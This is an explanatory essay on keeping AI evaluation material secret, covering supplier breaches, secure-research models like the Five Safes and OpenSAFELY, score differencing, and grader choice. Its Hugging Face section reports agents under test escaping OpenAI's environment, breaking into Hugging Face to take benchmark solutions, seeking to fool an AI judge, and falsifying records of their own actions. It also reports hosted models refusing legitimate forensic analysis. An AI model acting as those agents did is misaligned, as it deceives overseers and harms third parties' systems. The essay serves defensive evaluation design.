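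PyPI also recommends a cooldown, refusing any release less than, for example, three days old. That would have outlasted the two and a half hours in March. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that finds known vulnerabilities and lets urgent updates through. It works only if someone discovers the problem before it ends. A bug in the malicious code exposed this attack by overwhelming the engineer's laptop, but better-written code might have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

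A stolen key is less useful if the developer has restricted it to the model under test, the week of the test and the evaluator's network. LiteLLM has been moving to short-lived passwords for its own releases for much the same reason. But malicious code that runs during the test can use a valid key immediately, and the network restriction doesn't stop code running on the evaluator's own machine.

After a breach, the owner also has to replace every key. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, tried to do this on March 1 after an earlier theft, but the attackers kept some access. TeamPCP used that access less than three weeks later.

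Another option, which Kurmi recommends, is to let a machine connect only to approved addresses, so that a thief can't send stolen keys elsewhere. Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, sells a product that does this, but the advice suits evaluators particularly well because a machine that runs tests may need to reach little more than the model's API. The restriction is weaker if the approved addresses include a code-hosting site or another service that accepts uploads, because a thief could send the data there.

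All of these measures work on the evaluator's own computers, so none would have protected a file Mercor already held. An evaluator can require a supplier to take the same precautions, but it will usually have to rely on the supplier's assurances or an occasional audit. It has more control over what it hands over. It can divide a test among several graders so that none of them has all of it, remove the name of the model, and set a date for deleting each copy. However, graders who see only part of a test may mark less consistently and are less likely to notice a faulty question. A contract can also require prompt notice of a breach and let the customer suspend work, as Meta did, but suspension protects only the material the customer hasn't yet sent.

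A developer can control access to a model by giving each person at a vendor a separate account, checking that person's permission at the model itself, and closing the account when the work ends. Someone with a valid account can still let others use it. The developer might find this in its logs, but only if somebody is looking for it. Bloomberg reported that the group using Mythos still had access when its story came out.

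## The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a few months after criminals broke into Mercor, AI models broke into another of the industry's suppliers, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with some of their safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Both ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions without a person approving each step. Some of these agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where, according to OpenAI (2026), they obtained solutions to the test.

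Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20. For a week, anyone who stored test material at Hugging Face could not have known that a model under test might have been looking for it.

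### Where the answers were

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove that the attack works, the agent submits a flag, a secret string that it should be able to read only by taking control of the target. Nobody could have stolen a complete answer key, because Wang, Schiller and colleagues don't have a working attack for every task. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that they told its writer that only 60–70% of the tasks are probably solvable.

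Working attacks exist for some tasks. Some of the Linux tasks came from a public collection that includes full solutions. Every successful test run also leaves a transcript containing a working attack, and Wang and colleagues' runs solved 239 tasks between them. One dataset that drew the agents' interest to Hugging Face held records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, an older benchmark that supplied many of ExploitGym's tasks. Locking away the answer file therefore doesn't protect the answers if old transcripts remain on a shared drive.

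It isn't certain how many answers the agents found. Hugging Face's technical report of July 27 originally described "challenge solutions stored in five datasets", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company later softened this to five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks' challenges and solutions. The later wording appears in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report lists a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, and ten rows of a protected evaluation dataset.

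These could have been unofficial copies. ExploitGym is available on GitHub, so anyone can run it, solve some of the tasks and keep the results in a private account. Its maintainers, who had no part in running OpenAI's test, can't know everyone who has answers to it.

The agents may have wanted the grading rules more than the answers. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that within hours the agents had worked out from public information how to compute the flag for any task. But the ExploitGym paper also describes an AI judge that reads each transcript to check that the agent used the intended flaw. The agents hoped to learn how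 this judge worked so they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using the judge, so the computed flags alone would have earned a perfect score.

An evaluator can prevent that shortcut by generating flags from a random secret that exists only on the scoring side. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version of the benchmark in the UK government's collection of evaluations, separates the model from the scoring more generally. The model works in one container, a walled-off software environment, and an intermediary passes its submissions to other containers for scoring. This helps against a model that searches its own surroundings, but it can't protect another copy of the answers in a Hugging Face account. The owner of that copy could encrypt it before uploading and keep the key elsewhere, but would then lose the host's preview and search features, which are part of the reason to use it.

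### Scores and reuse after the breach

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and no unauthorised change in the software it ships. It also found that the agents had accessed no customer content beyond the five datasets, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Its network logs ruled out bulk extraction from the internal database, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against treating this as proof that no data was taken. The warning matters to benchmark owners because a whole answer key can be too small to show up as bulk extraction. The stolen CyberGym archive was only 16 MB.

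The agents also made new copies. One uploaded an encrypted version of the archive to a public dataset, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents' transcripts may contain more, so training a later model on them could contaminate it. OpenAI stopped training the research model and its derivatives on July 25, which removes the most direct risk. The transcripts still need the same protection as the original answers.

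Any scores from the affected runs are a poor measure of hacking ability, since an agent could have computed its flag. Flags can mislead even when no agent cheats this way. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them, so counting flags alone would have raised its score by 75%. Adding a judge helps only if the judge sees an accurate record, and Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. The examples they found were small experiments, but an evaluator should still keep a log that the agent can't reach.

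On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed it from its list of evaluations. Other users will have to decide whether to trust the tasks. Replacing the flags is easy, but it doesn't help if a model has learned a working attack. Switching on the standard defences that ExploitGym leaves off by default would stop many leaked attacks from working as written, but it also makes the test much harder. When Wang and colleagues did this, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. A model that had seen the original attack would still find it easier to adapt.

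The impossible tasks could help detect problems, because if a model passes one, either it cheated or the evaluator made a mistake. But the evaluator would need to know which tasks are impossible, and ExploitGym only estimates their share. Deliberately adding such tasks also risks encouraging cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

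### When hosted models refuse the material

Hugging Face's investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events containing sensitive data, including real attack commands and references to stolen credentials. They first tried commercial models through APIs (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left their systems.

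That last benefit applies only to the work with GLM-5.2. A provider can block a request only after receiving it, so Hugging Face had presumably already sent out some of the log material. If a provider refuses an evaluator's request, it returns no grade but still has the text, which it may keep longer because its systems flagged it.

Dangerous-capability tests are likely to have the same problem. ExploitGym's judge assesses only runs that captured a flag, so whoever operates the judge receives a collection of working attacks. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Those were requests to write attacks, and a provider might be more lenient about grading them, although providers blocked Hugging Face when it asked only for analysis.

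Refusals can also bias the result, because a grader is most likely to refuse to grade the most dangerous replies. Suppose a model gives 100 replies and 20 contain a working attack. If the grader refuses to grade half of those 20 and grades the other 90 replies correctly, an evaluator who drops the refusals will report 10 attacks in 90 replies, or 11%, instead of 20%. The evaluator should therefore count refusals separately and send those replies to another grader.

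Some services switch models instead of refusing outright. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5 wouldn't proofread his article about the breach and insisted on moving him to a less capable model. If this happened during grading, the weaker model would mark the most dangerous replies, so it's worth recording which model gave each mark.

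### Would verification be enough?

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, argues in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that the providers lacked "input verification". The provider received a request full of attack code and couldn't tell that the code came from the victim's own logs. OpenMined suggests attaching verifiable claims about who is asking, where the logs came from and why the requester needs the analysis. The provider could then make a narrow exception to its safeguards.

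OpenAI and Anthropic already have something like this based on identity. They lift their filters for security researchers they have approved, and Wang and colleagues used this access to run their main experiments. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. Unlike a company under attack, an evaluator knows in advance what it will need to send and can apply before the test.

Approval doesn't prevent every refusal, though. The filters are separate from the model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests. Even with the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times in the ExploitGym experiments.

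A customer's purpose is also much harder to verify than its identity. Hugging Face could have signed its logs to show where they came from, but the intruders had production credentials and might have been able to sign a request in its name. A provider could reduce this risk by letting an approved customer analyse existing attacks but not write new ones, which would be enough for most grading.

For a secret test, the bigger difficulty is that the provider still receives the text. Verification also attaches the evaluator's name to each prompt and identifies it as part of a safety test, so a developer that wanted to collect test questions could easily pick them out from millions of ordinary prompts. OpenMined's wider approach allows for this by treating the processing of data without exposing it as a separate guarantee. Verification alone could reduce refusals, but it wouldn't determine who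 keeps the material or who can read it.

### The choice of grader

Hosted models can grade very accurately when the question is well defined. Wang and colleagues had two experts decide whether each of 59 successful attacks had used the intended flaw. Both were unsure about one. On the other 58, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. In both of its mistakes, Claude gave credit for an attack on an unrelated flaw. A perfect score on 58 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, so the researchers sensibly used both judges in the main experiment. The two agreed on 294 of 313 attacks, and people settled the other 19.

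Open-ended analysis went less well. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to study the agents' transcripts and found that it made errors that a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

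There is less evidence about self-hosted graders. Hugging Face's work shows that GLM-5.2 can make sense of attack logs, but it doesn't compare the model's judgments with expert marks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, solved only four ExploitGym tasks, against 120 for GPT-5.5. A judge has to follow an attack even if it couldn't write one, and a model that weak at the task might miss a subtle failure. An evaluator could check this by having experts mark a sample and comparing their marks with the model's.

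People are still the standard for judging other graders, but they can't read everything. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work. In six days, the investigators used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. They thought the job would have been impossible in that time without AI.

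A self-hosted model costs more at the start but less for each additional reply. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Hugging Face used a compressed version that stores most of them in about four bits each, so the weights alone are roughly 370 GB. Running a model that large normally requires renting or buying a server with several graphics processors and paying someone to operate it. An institute that regularly tests dangerous capabilities could probably justify the expense, but a small group running one test a year might not be able to.

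Self-hosting keeps the material more secret than the other automated options, although a tampered software library could still leak it. If the graders are human, an evaluator's own experts can work on a machine with no internet connection, but using contractors carries the risks seen in the Mercor case.

A hosted judge exposes less data if it belongs to the developer whose model is being tested. That developer already has the model's replies, so it learns only the marking rules. Anthropic's runs of Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitGym used only Claude as the judge, which kept the transcripts of a restricted model off a rival's servers. However, the runs had no second judge to check Claude's verdicts, and Claude had made both of the mistakes found in the comparison with experts.

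The best graders for replies that would be dangerous in the wrong hands are probably two different self-hosted models, with the evaluator's own experts marking a random sample and every case where the models disagree. Hosted graders make more sense for harmless replies, or where the self-hosted models do badly on the expert sample and the developer has agreed to strict terms. Hugging Face advises security teams to choose and check a model before they need it. Evaluators should do the same, and include some of their most dangerous material in the check, because open-weight models can refuse. GLM-5.1 refused 23 times in the ExploitGym experiments.

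## Statistics agencies and the Five Safes

An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by keeping the sensitive material in one place and giving people access to it there. Statistics agencies have worked this way for more than twenty years. They have promised to keep the census returns, tax records and business surveys they hold confidential, but much research needs more detail than published averages provide. An economist studying how small firms respond to a tax change needs microdata, with a separate record for each firm. The agency lets approved researchers analyse the records in a trusted research environment, a computing system it controls, rather than sending them copies. It checks their results before releasing them.

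### The UK's Secure Research Service

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs one of these systems, the Secure Research Service. In July 2026, ONS counted 868 active projects there, and 254 had started in the previous twelve months. ONS also listed 149 datasets in the service's catalogue. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), from a partnership that helps fund the service, has the latest figures for researchers, with more than 6,000 accredited and about 1,900 working on projects at any one time.

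To become accredited, a researcher has to attend a training session and pass an online test, according to SCADR's *ONS Safe Researcher Training (ONS-SRT)*. Anyone renewing full accreditation has to pass the test again, and ONS rechecks their qualifications or experience. Some researchers reach ONS data through the UK Data Service, an academic archive. For most of its controlled datasets, they must be in the UK and belong to a UK organisation that takes legal responsibility for their access, according to the service's *Apply to access ONS data*.

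Each project needs its own approval. The application sets out the aims, the methods and the data required. Reviewers check whether the project is feasible and ethical, the data owner may have to agree, and the UK Statistics Authority makes the final decision. According to ONS, the median time from application to approval in the year to September 2026 was 50 working days, or 33 excluding the time when applications were with the researchers. The data then took a median of 17 more working days to become available, bringing the total to about three months.

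An evaluator with a few weeks to test a model before its release couldn't wait that long. But the UK system approves people and projects separately, so a researcher can already be accredited when a new project comes up. Developers and evaluators could similarly vet staff and agree on standard terms well before there is a model to test.

Approved researchers can work from their office or home if their employer has a security agreement with ONS and the data's owner allows it. Some datasets are available only in a supervised "safe room". Researchers may use machine learning to produce tables, charts or code, but they can't take out a trained model because it might retain details of individual records.

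ONS staff check the results before releasing them. An older ONS bulletin allowed five working days for this, but the count restarted each time a researcher answered a query. Another bulletin, ONS's *Service updates*, gave an average of about 15 days. ONS has since replaced three levels of clearance with one, partly to save time, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

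### The US research data centers

The US system relies more on physical sites. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* counts 37 sites, which the Bureau runs with universities and other research institutions. Seven federal agencies provide data through them, according to the Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*. An older Bureau count lists more than 600 finished or ongoing projects that used the Bureau's own records.

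Researchers there take on much the same legal duties as the Bureau's employees. According to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), they need Special Sworn Status, and they face a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both if they disclose confidential information. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life. Applicants must have lived in the US for at least three of the past five years, and researchers repeat their security training every year. A project using Census data must also benefit the Bureau's own data programmes.

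The laboratory contains thin clients, which are computers without hard drives that connect to the Bureau's servers. The tax and census files never reach the site. The thin clients have no internet access, and researchers can't bring in laptops or USB drives. They may play downloaded music on their phones but not make calls, and they must leave any handwritten notes in the room. Some projects qualify for remote access.

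Outside the laboratory, researchers can't discuss results that the Bureau hasn't cleared, even with colleagues on the same project. Merely revealing that a particular firm is in the data counts as a disclosure. Evaluators may need a similar rule for dangerous-capability tests, because a list of the pathogens covered could help an attacker who never sees the test questions.

Researchers should allow at least six weeks for a typical release of results, and longer if it goes to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. They can get a faster answer if they ask to release only whether each estimate is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. When a project ends, its files stay on the server for two years and then move to backup tape. Keeping the files helps researchers reproduce their work, but a developer might object to an evaluator keeping transcripts from an unreleased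 model for that long.

### Five adjustable controls

Both services combine several kinds of protection. In 2003, ONS staff devised a framework to explain such a combination to their board, and it later became known as the Five Safes. In the standard account, from 2016, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, define each "safe" by a question:

- **Safe projects:** Is this an appropriate use of the data?
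- **Safe people:** Can the agency trust the researchers to use the data appropriately?
- **Safe data:** How much risk is there that the data itself will identify someone?
- **Safe settings:** Does the place or system of access limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe outputs:** Could the results reveal confidential information?

"Safe" here describes a scale. Safe data can still contain people's medical histories, and the question is how easily someone could tell whose they are. An agency can accept more risk on one scale if it has stronger controls on others. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, show how it might release the same dataset in three ways:

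| Control | Open data | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Online application | Application reviewed by staff |
| People | None | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Online guidance | Isolated computer system |
| Outputs | None | None | Staff check all results |
| Data | Full anonymisation | Less detail, such as on location | Names and other direct identifiers removed |

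Open data needs heavy anonymisation because the agency controls nothing else. Records in a secure facility can stay detailed, which makes them more useful. Desai and colleagues therefore recommend settling the other four controls first and removing detail only to address the remaining risk.

They also recommend considering each control separately before judging them as a whole. Whether a study of cancer rates is a proper use of hospital records doesn't depend on which computer the researcher will use. If the study is proper but no secure computer is available, the agency should refuse access, but it will know that it needs a secure computer rather than a different study.

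The final judgment has to cover all five because they affect one another. Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from people ignoring inconvenient rules. Tightening the settings can therefore make people less safe. In one case, the terms of access required researchers to destroy every copy of a file at the end of a project, including backups, so they loaded the data each morning and removed it before the nightly backup ran.

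The threat of prison may deter researchers less than the American penalties suggest. Desai and colleagues knew of no statistics agency that had brought a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. In their experience, researchers take the threat of losing data access or funding much more seriously.

### Criticisms and replies

The UK and Australia have written the framework into law, which worries some security researchers. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, compare it to a house of cards because one failure can bring down the rest. They think its weakest part is trust in people. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then do something else, or record the screen during a remote session. Even in a locked laboratory, the researcher can memorise data.

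Green and Ritchie reply that the framework has never treated the five controls as independent. That isn't quite fair to the critics, because Desai and colleagues, including Ritchie, titled one of their two main principles "Dimensions are independent". They meant that an agency should be able to assess each control separately as far as possible, but a reader could easily conclude that the controls also fail separately. An agency can avoid this mistake by asking, for each control, what would still protect the data if that control failed.

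Culnane and colleagues also object that an organisation can call its data safe without meeting any technical standard. They prefer methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to results that no single record can change them much. Green and Ritchie answer that the framework helps people think and was never meant to certify anything. They mock a UK government organisation that describes itself as "Five Safes compliant". They also argue that precise risk figures depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants.

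Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, see less of a conflict. Differential privacy can measure part of the safety of data and outputs, and an agency can decide how much noise to add based on its other controls. This seems the best answer, but Culnane and colleagues still have a good point that working through the five questions doesn't establish that an arrangement is safe enough. Someone has to set a standard and test against it.

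In *The success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model*, Humpherson, of the UK's statistics regulator, makes the narrower complaint that researchers often don't know in advance which variables will matter, and may need fresh approval if they guess wrong. He suggests approving broader programmes of research. Ritchie told him that fear of waiting for new approval encourages researchers to ask for as much data as possible at the start. An evaluator exploring an unfamiliar model would have the same incentive if every unexpected finding required a new agreement with the developer.

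The Australian Computer Society has proposed five more safes, including "safe response" for dealing with accidents and "safe lifecycle" for risks that change over time. Green and Ritchie think the original five already cover these, but agree that naming them may force organisations to plan for them. Changes over time matter for outputs because a result that reveals nothing confidential today may do so once someone publishes another result.

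### How agencies check outputs

The simplest check is a minimum count. If a village has only one dentist, a table of average income by occupation reveals that dentist's income. An agency may therefore require at least ten people or firms behind every figure, an example from Desai and colleagues. The US centers count people or households for social data, and both firms and their individual sites for business data.

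Business figures also need a dominance rule, which blocks a total if the largest contributors make up too much of it. Suppose twelve firms in an industry have combined sales of $100 million, and the largest has $90 million. The total meets a minimum count of ten firms. But a rival with sales of $6 million can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest firm sells at most $94 million, which is within 5% of the actual figure.

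A figure can pass both checks and still reveal private information about someone. If a table shows that all 15 workers at a small factory earn less than $20,000, anyone who knows that a neighbour works there learns that the neighbour earns less than that. Desai and colleagues therefore prefer to use numerical limits as rules of thumb. After hearing the researcher's case, a trained checker can block a table that meets the limits or release one that doesn't. Fixed rules are better suited to automatic checking and require less skill, but they have to be very strict to catch unusual cases, so they also block harmless results.

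Desai and colleagues cite a report that the first system to use flexible checking cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable European ones, though they acknowledge that differences between institutions make such comparisons difficult. Careful checking requires staff, and US statistical agencies have had substantially fewer since early 2025, according to the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026).

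Differencing is the hardest problem to spot. If an agency publishes total wages for 50 workers and then for 49 of the same workers, subtracting one total from the other gives the missing person's wage, even though both tables pass a minimum count of ten. FSRDC calls the leftover group an "implicit sample" and requires researchers to report its size too. It also tracks everything a project has released, so splitting a large request into several small ones doesn't avoid review. Some of the numerical limits are confidential.

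### Subtracting two test scores

The same thing can happen with a private AI test. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model answered 122 of 200 questions correctly, and later drops one question and reports 121 of 199. The number of correct answers fell by one, so the model got the dropped question right.

This works only if both reports use the same replies and marks. Models can answer differently each time, so if the evaluator reran the test, the change might come from another question. The result also means little unless the reader knows which question is missing. A reader who knows that it asked for a working attack on a particular program learns that the model can produce one.

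If the developer has kept the prompts and replies in its logs, it can also look up the model's answer to the missing question, which it now knows is correct, and so gain one entry in the answer key. A developer that could ask for scores on any subset of questions could work out the mark for every question this way.

Publishing percentages doesn't reliably prevent this. To one decimal place, the first score is 61.0%. The second is 60.8% if the model got the missing question right and 61.3% if it got it wrong, so a reader can still tell which happened. Rounding to whole numbers hides the answer here, because all three scores become 61%. But if the first score had been 123 out of 200, or 61.5%, it would round to 62%. The second would round to 61% if the model got the missing question right and 62% if it got it wrong, so even the rounded scores would reveal the answer.

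A safer policy is to remove questions in batches of at least ten. The difference in scores then shows only how many of the ten the model got right, unless it got all or none of them right. But a faulty question may stay in the test until there are nine others to remove with it. The evaluator could also add a random error of a point or two to each published score. One question out of 200 is worth only half a point, so the error would usually hide its effect. The added error would also make the score only slightly less accurate, because the score already has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the questions are a sample of a wider subject. The evaluator would have to publish the same altered figure each time, because readers could average out fresh errors.

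Readers can also subtract one score from another within a single report. If an evaluator gives a total for 200 questions and separate scores for 120 on biology and 77 on chemistry, readers can work out the score on the remaining three. Before publishing, a checker should compare each new score with every earlier one, including those the evaluator gave the developer privately, and check that any group of leftover questions meets the minimum count. A statistics agency sees everything that leaves its own system, but if several organisations use the same test, someone has to keep a shared record.

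### Two owners, one of them on trial

Each of the five controls has a counterpart in an AI evaluation, but it has to protect two sets of secrets:

| Control | Protecting the developer's model | Protecting the evaluator's test |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | The evaluator runs only the agreed kinds of test | The developer uses the questions only to run the test, not for training |
| People | The developer approves the evaluator's staff and graders | The evaluator knows who at the developer can read the prompts |
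| Settings | The evaluator can't copy the weights or take out transcripts freely | The developer's logs don't keep the questions |
| Data | The evaluator gets only the access the test needs | The developer sees no more of the questions and answers than it has to |
| Outputs | A checker removes trade secrets and dangerous details from the report | A checker makes sure the scores don't give away answers |

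AI developers call a model's replies "outputs", but in the Five Safes those replies are closer to data, since the evaluator still has to analyse them, and they may contain a working attack. In the Five Safes, "outputs" are the scores, quotations and conclusions that leave the secure system.

AI evaluations differ from statistical research in who is in charge. Bailie and Gong describe the Five Safes as a self-assessment, in which one organisation holds the data and decides how to share it. A statistics agency can read a researcher's code without doing the researcher much harm. In an AI evaluation, the mutual privacy problem means that each side needs its own assessment, and a control that reassures one side may alarm the other. For example, the US centers keep system logs to hold researchers accountable, but a developer that logged an evaluator's work in the same way would be collecting the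 test set.

Some secure-access systems limit what each side sees. In one that Bailie and Gong describe, researchers write their analysis code using synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. The agency then runs the code on the real data and checks the results. OpenSAFELY, an English health-data service, also keeps researchers away from the real records. An evaluator could similarly write its test software using a public model and send it to the developer to run on the secret model, though the test questions would still need separate protection.

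The other difference is that one of the owners is being evaluated. A developer checking a report on its own model has a reason to prefer some findings to others. It could describe an embarrassing transcript as a trade secret, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that was true. An agency's checkers usually have no such reason, because most studies of wages or health reveal little about the agency itself. Agencies aren't entirely free of this conflict, though. Desai and colleagues ask whether an agency should approve a project that might criticise it, and the US centers won't release results outside a project's approved scope.

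Social media companies are a closer comparison, because they hold data that outsiders need to judge them. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) covers X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024. X ended free API access in 2023 and introduced prices of up to $5,000 a month, and Meta shut down its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. All four companies still gave commercial partners extensive access. Burnat and Davidson found that restrictions on researchers tended to come within six months of a company introducing new AI features. The companies may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but they may also have wanted to charge more for data that had become valuable for training AI.

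An evaluator also has less power than a statistics agency to punish misuse. An agency can withdraw access from a researcher who breaks the rules, and the researcher wants to keep that access. If a developer trains on an evaluator's questions, the evaluator can refuse to test the developer's models again, but the developer may be glad to avoid the test.

Developers still need a way to protect real secrets before publication. The two sides could agree in advance on a short list of grounds for removing material, and let someone independent settle disputes. As another safeguard, the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* list each accredited project with its researchers, data and approval date. A similar register for AI evaluations would let outsiders notice when a test had started but no result had appeared.

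## Health research with OpenSAFELY and MedPerf

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patient records without seeing any of them. Researchers write their code, send it to run where the records are, and get back only tables and charts. In most other trusted research environments, approved researchers can look at individual records, usually through a remote desktop. A team led from the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY on behalf of NHS England during the COVID-19 pandemic. It covers the GP records of more than 99% of England's population, according to Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply GPs' record systems.

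### How OpenSAFELY runs a study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients taking a certain blood-pressure drug have more falls. OpenSAFELY's documentation describes a workflow along these lines:

1. The researcher writes a query saying which patients to include and which facts about them to extract.
2. The software generates dummy data, which are made-up records with the same structure as the real ones.
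3. The researcher writes the analysis and tests it on the dummy data until it runs without errors.
4. The researcher puts the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and requests a run through OpenSAFELY's jobs website.
5. The platform runs the code on the real records inside the data centre.
6. The researcher logs in to a secure server, looks at the resulting tables and charts, and asks to release some of them.
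7. Trained checkers review these and release the safe ones to the jobs website, where at first only people on the project can see them.

OpenSAFELY makes its dummy data without using the real records, so code written with the dummy data can't contain a patient's details. The synthetic data that some agencies give researchers, by contrast, usually start from real records and may contain traces of them.

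Dummy data don't reproduce the relationships between variables, so the researcher can't use them to find out whether enough patients took the drug and then fell to make the study worthwhile. Nab and colleagues also acknowledge that problems can take longer to solve when nobody can look at the data. If some real records contain an impossible date, for example, the code may fail in a way that never came up in testing.

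Checking seems fairly quick. The Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that runs the platform, aims to respond within seven days and says many responses come much sooner (*The OpenSAFELY output checking service*, 2023). The US research data centers tell researchers to allow at least six weeks. A researcher whose table fails the check must fix and resubmit it. The platform also records these exchanges, and many results never leave the secure server, according to the Bennett Institute (2025).

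### What the public log adds

OpenSAFELY keeps patient records secret, but its live public dashboard lets outsiders see what researchers are doing with them. For each run, the dashboard lists what the code does, who requested the run and when, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). Researchers must publish the code when they publish their results or within 12 months of running it on real data, whichever comes first.

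This lets a patient or GP check that a project approved to study falls didn't also look at, say, abortions. It also makes selective reporting easier to spot. If a drug has no effect and a researcher tests it in 20 independent groups of patients at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only the group where the drug seemed to work can look convincing, but readers can find the other 19 tests in the log.

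Other researchers can also check the code for mistakes and rerun it on dummy data. By January 2024, researchers at 11 organisations had completed 59 papers using OpenSAFELY and had shared the code for all of them. In medical research generally, code is shared for fewer than 0.5% of papers. The comparison mostly shows that a compulsory rule works, since OpenSAFELY requires its users to share their code. Published code isn't always usable. Nab and colleagues cite a study of shared files written in the programming language R, which found that 74% failed to run and 56% still failed after the study's team had cleaned them up. OpenSAFELY reduces this problem by keeping old versions of its software available. But TPP's database is rebuilt every week, so the same code may give slightly different results later.

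The log can't stop misuse while it is happening. Code may stay private for up to a year, and until it is published, patients depend on limits on what the code can do and on the people who check the results. Outsiders also have to trust that the platform's operators logged everything that ran.

### How UK Biobank data got out

UK Biobank, by contrast, began letting approved researchers download records to their own computers in 2012, after removing names and other direct identifiers. It holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank says downloading was the only feasible way to share data on that scale at the time.

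In March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally published some of this data online dozens of times. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. With one volunteer's permission, a reporter found that person's diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

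Many of these leaks happened when researchers published their code on GitHub, a good practice that scientific journals often ask for, and uploaded participants' data with it by mistake. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that this can happen with any script that has run on the data. OpenSAFELY's researchers also publish their code on GitHub, but they have no records to upload.

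The next case was deliberate. On April 14, an anonymous email told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 suspicious listings. Most offered either help with analysis or already public statistics, but three seemed to offer participants' records. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June. In two of the three cases, the hospitals involved said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The committee hadn't found a clear explanation for the third case, and it couldn't independently verify what the hospitals had told it. It believes that nobody bought the data, although a company working for UK Biobank obtained a genuine extract linked to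 one listing.

By then, UK Biobank had supposedly stopped most downloads. Since 2024, nearly all new work had taken place on its online platform, which blocked researchers from downloading the files UK Biobank supplied. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked whether a "results" file contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data files and exported them as results.

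UK Biobank had been using the Five Safes throughout. Its main failure was in safe outputs, which it interpreted as reviewing researchers' publications, but the files behind a paper have already left by the time the paper appears. Safe settings had been weak since 2012, because asking researchers by contract to keep data secure doesn't control what happens on their computers. Safe people also failed, because vetting an account's owner doesn't stop a colleague from borrowing the account.

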